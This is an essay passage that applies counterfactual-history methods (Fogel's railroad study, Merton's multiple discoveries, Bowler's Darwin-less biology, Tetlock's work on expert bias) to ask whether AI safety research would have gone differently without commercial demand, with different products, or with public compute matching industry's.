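The minimal-rewrite rule is hard to apply to claims about markets. Imagining an industry with different customers is harder than imagining an assassin missing, because whatever changed the customers would have changed much else. Levy also says that choosing a different option counts as a small change if leaders nearly chose it or overlooked it by accident, but not if they rejected it because it cost too much. If a company turned down a safer design because of its cost, a historian who imagines the company choosing it must also imagine different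 prices, laws or buyers.

The historian Paul Schroeder asked how much would have had to change to avoid the First World War, and concluded that the changes were too many and too difficult. This approach suits AI better than imagining one event removed, because commercial demand is not a single event.

The philosopher Martin Bunzl defended counterfactuals in the *American Historical Review* in 2004. History News Network's *Counter-factual History* (2004) reports that he conceded many of them have no serious historical purpose, but described ways to make important points with them. Levy credits Bunzl with the idea of a "horizon of possibility", which limits historians to what could have happened at the time. For AI in 2012, that horizon includes a publicly funded laboratory with more computers, but not a general-purpose system with a proof of safety.

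### A world without railways

The best-known attempt to calculate a counterfactual is Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Historians then believed that railways had been indispensable to the growth of the United States. According to the economic historian Lance Davis, Fogel at first believed this too.

Fogel imagined a country without railways that moved its goods by river, canal and wagon. He included canals that had never been built but probably would have been if there were no railways. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* recalls that he jokingly called himself the most ambitious "canal builder" in history.

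He then estimated the "social saving", which is the extra cost of moving the same goods without railways. If a country ships 10 million tons a year, and each ton costs $6 by rail and $7 by water, the social saving is $10 million. In an economy that produces $1 billion a year, that is 1% of output.

For trade between regions, Fogel studied wheat, corn, beef and pork. He estimated how much ten Midwestern markets had to sell and how much nearly 200 areas in the East and South needed to buy, then compared costs by rail and water on a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes. Freight rates alone understated the cost of water transport, so he added the cost of lost cargoes, slower journeys, and canals that froze in winter. He estimated that the railways saved 0.6% of national output, and would have saved only 1.3% if they had carried everything free.

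For farm produce moving within regions, the saving was between 1.0% and 1.2%, after allowing for the extra canals and better roads. Davis sums up the book as concluding that, without railways, Americans would have reached their income per person of 1 January 1890 three months later, by 31 March.

Fogel suggested that without railways people would have developed other technology, including the motor car. The philosopher Jon Elster found this logically inconsistent, because engineers who could build a car could also have built a railway. This is a good objection to the argument about cars, but it does little to weaken Fogel's estimate, which relies mostly on canals.

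A more damaging objection is that the social saving counts only the cost of transport. Railways also let factories reach distant customers and grow to a more efficient size. Economists who include such effects have since estimated much larger gains from railways than Fogel did. Davis also mentions a smaller flaw, which is that Fogel described a mathematical method for finding the cheapest routes but assumed the answer instead of running it.

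The study is still a good model, because Fogel named his alternative and gave a figure that others could dispute. When he had to guess, he usually chose the assumption that made railways look more important. For example, he assumed that farms and markets would stay where they were, though without railways some would have moved closer to water.

A technology can take over a market even if it is only slightly better than its rival. *Railroads in American Economic Growth* calls the railways' defeat of the canals "beyond dispute", and one waterway after another closed. But shippers will abandon a canal for a railway that is only slightly cheaper. Likewise, the dominance of transformers doesn't show how much people would have lost with another design.

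Nobody could yet repeat Fogel's calculation for safer AI designs. He could look up what canals charged because they were still running in the nineteenth century, but no such prices exist for a general-purpose AI with a proof of safety.

### Would somebody have found it anyway?

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other scientists made them again. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded from cases like these that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). This idea was itself a multiple. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed it out over the previous century and a half.

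AI has also had discoveries that several people made independently. Between 1970 and the mid-1980s, several people worked out backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a neural network's connections. In 2011, a Swiss laboratory won image-recognition contests with neural networks trained on graphics chips, a year before Hinton's group in Toronto got its famous result. So deep learning would very probably have succeeded without Hinton's students.

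Merton's evidence is incomplete, though, because a list of discoveries that people made twice can't include those that nobody made. It is also better evidence about discoveries than about choices. Two laboratories may both find that a model can reason in its internal numbers, but either might still decide not to sell such a model.

The philosopher Ian Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asked whether, if a scientific result is correct, any other successful investigation of the same subject would have reached it, at least implicitly. Inevitabilists say yes, while contingentists think a different science could have been just as successful. Kinzel, in *Are the results of science contingent or inevitable?*, reports that Hacking placed himself at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 was strongly inevitabilist. Kinzel doubts that history can settle the dispute,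 because either side can explain away any case the other brings.

Engineering could more easily have developed differently than physics, because there are many ways to build a working reactor but perhaps only one correct mass for the electron. There may also be many ways to build a capable AI.

### Biology without Darwin or Mendel

The historian Peter Bowler imagined that Darwin had drowned on the voyage of the *Beagle*. In *What If Darwin Had Never Existed?* (2013), an extract from his book published in Popular Science, he argues that biologists would still have accepted evolution in the late nineteenth century, but on the basis of other theories. Most would not have noticed natural selection until the early twentieth century. Biologists would have ended up with roughly today's theories, but would have put them together in a different order.

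Bowler thinks the order matters mainly for public attitudes. He argues that racism and ideologies of national struggle would have flourished anyway, with support from rival theories of evolution, so nobody would blame natural selection for them. He says he took up the exercise hoping to undermine the claim that Darwin's theory inspired such ideas, which is the kind of motive Carr warned about. But Bowler does have evidence, since opponents of Darwinism lent support to those ideologies.

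An earlier statement by Evans seems to conflict with this. Radick (2016), in *Experimenting with the scientific past*, quotes him as saying that Nazi ideology could not have developed as it did without the language of social Darwinism. Both historians could be right, because Evans was imagining history without that language and Bowler was imagining it without one man's theory.

Radick's own case is the biologist W. F. R. Weldon. In 1900 three botanists independently published results like those Gregor Mendel had obtained from crossing peas decades earlier. Mendel had treated peas as either green or yellow, but Weldon collected peas from commercial breeders and found every shade in between. In modern terms, he thought a gene's effect depended on other genes and on the environment. Weldon died in 1906 with a book on inheritance nearly finished, and Mendel's followers won the debate. Radick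 argues that their victory was not inevitable.

Radick and two colleagues at the University of Leeds also ran an experiment, in which they taught about thirty humanities students a genetics course built on Weldon's ideas. The course began with heart disease and its many causes instead of Mendel's peas. They compared these students with a similar number of biology students on an ordinary course. By the end, the humanities students believed less strongly that genes determine what people are like, while the biology students' views had hardly changed.

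The comparison is weak because, as Radick admits, the two groups differed in subject, teacher and number of lectures. But researchers could test a neglected AI design in the same way, by taking it up again and seeing what comes of it.

### Experts and convenient histories

Tetlock tested Carr's suspicion that people accept the counterfactuals they like. Starting in the 1990s, he asked specialists in world politics about events that never happened and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

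Liberal specialists tended to think Soviet communism would have become milder if Stalin had lost power early, while conservative ones tended to think it would have stayed brutal under any leader. Conservatives were also more likely to believe that the Cold War would have lasted longer without President Reagan's tough policies. The specialists knew the same history, but they relied on their general theories to judge what would have happened otherwise.

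Tetlock also described imaginary discoveries in the Soviet archives to specialists, varying the finding but not the research methods. The specialists found more faults with the methods when the finding went against their own view.

Levy notes that thinking about alternatives can reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to see whatever happened as bound to happen. But it can also make too many outcomes seem likely. When Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow had experts imagine in detail how the Cuban missile crisis might have ended in war, the probabilities the experts gave could add up to more than 100%.

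People who argue about AI are open to the same bias. Someone who distrusts large companies can easily picture professors building a safer AI, while someone who trusts markets can just as easily picture those professors achieving nothing. Both can check for the bias by asking whether they would accept the same evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion.

The three alternative histories below also need that check, since nobody seems to have tested them systematically. The real events in them are on record, but the steps from those events to what would have happened are the author's own reasoning, which is labelled as conjecture wherever it appears.

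### No company hiring after 2012

A small change to history would not have stopped every company from hiring university AI researchers after the 2012 image contest. Google paid $44 million for Hinton's three-person firm after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid. If Google had dropped out, another company would have hired the three researchers.

To imagine AI research without commercial demand, a historian would have to remove every buyer. They can't consistently suppose that neural networks worked but companies had no use for them, because a network that recognises objects can also search photographs. A legal ban on hiring would remove companies' demand for researchers, and university salaries as high as Google's would offset it, but neither was close to happening.

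The closest real comparison is the period before 2012. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from government, supported Hinton from 1987. In 2004, when most of the field had lost interest in neural networks, it started a small programme led by Hinton that included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. This shows that modest public funding can keep an unpopular idea alive for years without customers.

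Universities also made some of the later discoveries. Researchers at the University of Montreal introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, three years before a group at Google built the transformer around it.

Academics would probably have developed something like the transformer within a few years of 2017, though this is conjecture. They would have taken much longer to scale it up. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to Sam Altman. Governments spend that much on telescopes and particle accelerators, but only after years of committee review.

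The effect on safety research is harder to judge. Before 2012, neural network researchers had no customers influencing their work, but they still did very little research on controlling powerful AI, at a time when their networks could barely tell a cat from a dog. Donors would still have funded some safety research. In 2015, for instance, the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million to 37 research teams, mostly with Elon Musk's money.

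Much depends on whether one compares the two histories at the same date or at the same level of AI. Suppose that without companies, AI had advanced half as fast and safety research had gone at two-thirds of its actual speed. By 2026 there would have been a third less safety research. But AI would have taken twice as long to reach any given level, so by then there would have been 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33 times, as much safety research. If safety research had gone at only a third of its actual speed, there would have been about 0.67 times as much at the same level of AI.

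A history without companies would have been better for safety only if their absence had slowed AI development more than it slowed safety research. That is plausible, because companies paid for most of the very large models, while some safety research needs only small ones. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to be confident of this.

### The same companies with different products

Suppose the companies had hired the same people but sold something other than chatbots. The smallest change to history that could have led to this is OpenAI not releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. But Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude that summer and held it back, and DeepMind had a chatbot too. ChatGPT's release looks more like the shots in Berlin than the Battle of Marathon, because without it the boom would probably have come some months later.

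AI research would have been lastingly different only if the buyers had been different, for example hospitals, airlines and electricity grids that had to satisfy a regulator before using AI. But a model that can answer a doctor's questions can answer anybody's, and the company selling it would soon have noticed this. Keeping the model off the public market would have taken a law like those restricting the sale of medicines, and that law would deserve much of the credit for any improvement in safety.

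OpenAI's early years offer a partial comparison, because many of the same people worked there before it had a product. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015 so that it could do research without having to earn a return. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations over the following years.

OpenAI did important safety work in this period that did not depend on paying customers. It researched learning from human preferences in 2017 and debate between AI systems in 2018. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse.

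Yet OpenAI also put much of its effort into agents for the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that learned by trial and error. These were the same kind of system as the game-trained agents that were harder to instruct than language models. So even without customers, OpenAI did not simply choose the safer designs. It was also already competing, since its founders had wanted a rival to Google's DeepMind.

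OpenAI began as a non-profit but created a profit-making company in March 2019, explaining that it would need to invest billions of dollars, largely in computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Investors therefore changed OpenAI before it had a popular product. This suggests that the cost of large models put the laboratory under commercial pressure as much as customers' tastes did.

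The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI was small, its models were weak by today's standards, and it had recruited people who worried about safety. Several of them later joined Anthropic, a company with customers, and did safety research there.

Historians can only guess how different products would have changed safety research. The topics would probably have changed more than the amount of research. A hospital needs to know when a model is wrong, and an electricity company might have paid for proofs about a narrow control system. Far fewer people would have studied flattery by models, since a system that balances a power grid isn't used for conversation.

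Designs might have changed too. A model that only reads X-rays can't help anyone build a weapon, so a market for narrow systems would probably have reduced some of the worst risks. But it might also have deprived researchers of one of their best tools, the readable reasoning that came from general language models. A specialised image system doesn't need to write out its reasoning in English.

### Public funders with equal computing power

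In the last of these histories, companies do what they did, but governments give public researchers as much computing power as companies have. The private sector had an 80% share in 2025, so public capacity would have had to be at least four times as large as it was.

Taxpayers would have wanted a reason to pay for that. Governments have usually spent on this scale for defence, prestige or health, and these aims come with their own demands, as defence did with the submarine reactor.

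AI research has concentrated on one approach even when the money came from a military funder with no customers. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for large AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon, and imposed few conditions. The researchers mostly chose symbolic AI, and neural networks got little of the money.

Conditions came later, when a 1969 law required the Defense Department to support only research with a direct connection to military needs. In 1983 the agency, by then called DARPA, began a programme that spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its goals included products for the military as a customer: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles.

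The military also paid for a kind of safety that the commercial market neglected. It wanted computers that spies could not break into, and its 1983 security standard required mathematical verification of a system's design for the highest rating. Starting in 2012, DARPA funded software with security proofs for vehicles such as a pilotless helicopter. Professional hackers who already had access to one part of the helicopter's computer could not take over the rest. This is some of the best evidence that a buyer with a strong reason to want safety by design can get it, at least for a narrow system.

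However, public researchers might not have chosen a different design for general-purpose AI. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers, organised by the company Hugging Face, used a French state supercomputer to train BLOOM, a transformer language model about the same size as GPT-3. They could have tried another design, but they chose the transformer because they knew it and wanted a model that worked.

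The rest of this argument is conjecture. If academics had had as much computing power as companies, they would probably have found much the same methods and published more of them. Safety research would probably have benefited, because outsiders could have studied dangerous behaviour in the largest models without asking a developer's permission. They could also have published unwelcome results without harming a product.

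The gain might have been modest. Universities devote a slightly smaller share of their papers to safety than the leading companies do, and more chips would not have changed the criteria for permanent academic jobs. Academics would still have lacked companies' records of how people use AI. Governments with enormous computers might also have raced each other, with more secrecy than companies have now.

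Unlike the other two histories, this one could be tested soon. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power for AI. If a lack of computing power has kept academics away from safety research on large models, those who win an allocation should do more of that research than similar applicants who narrowly miss one.
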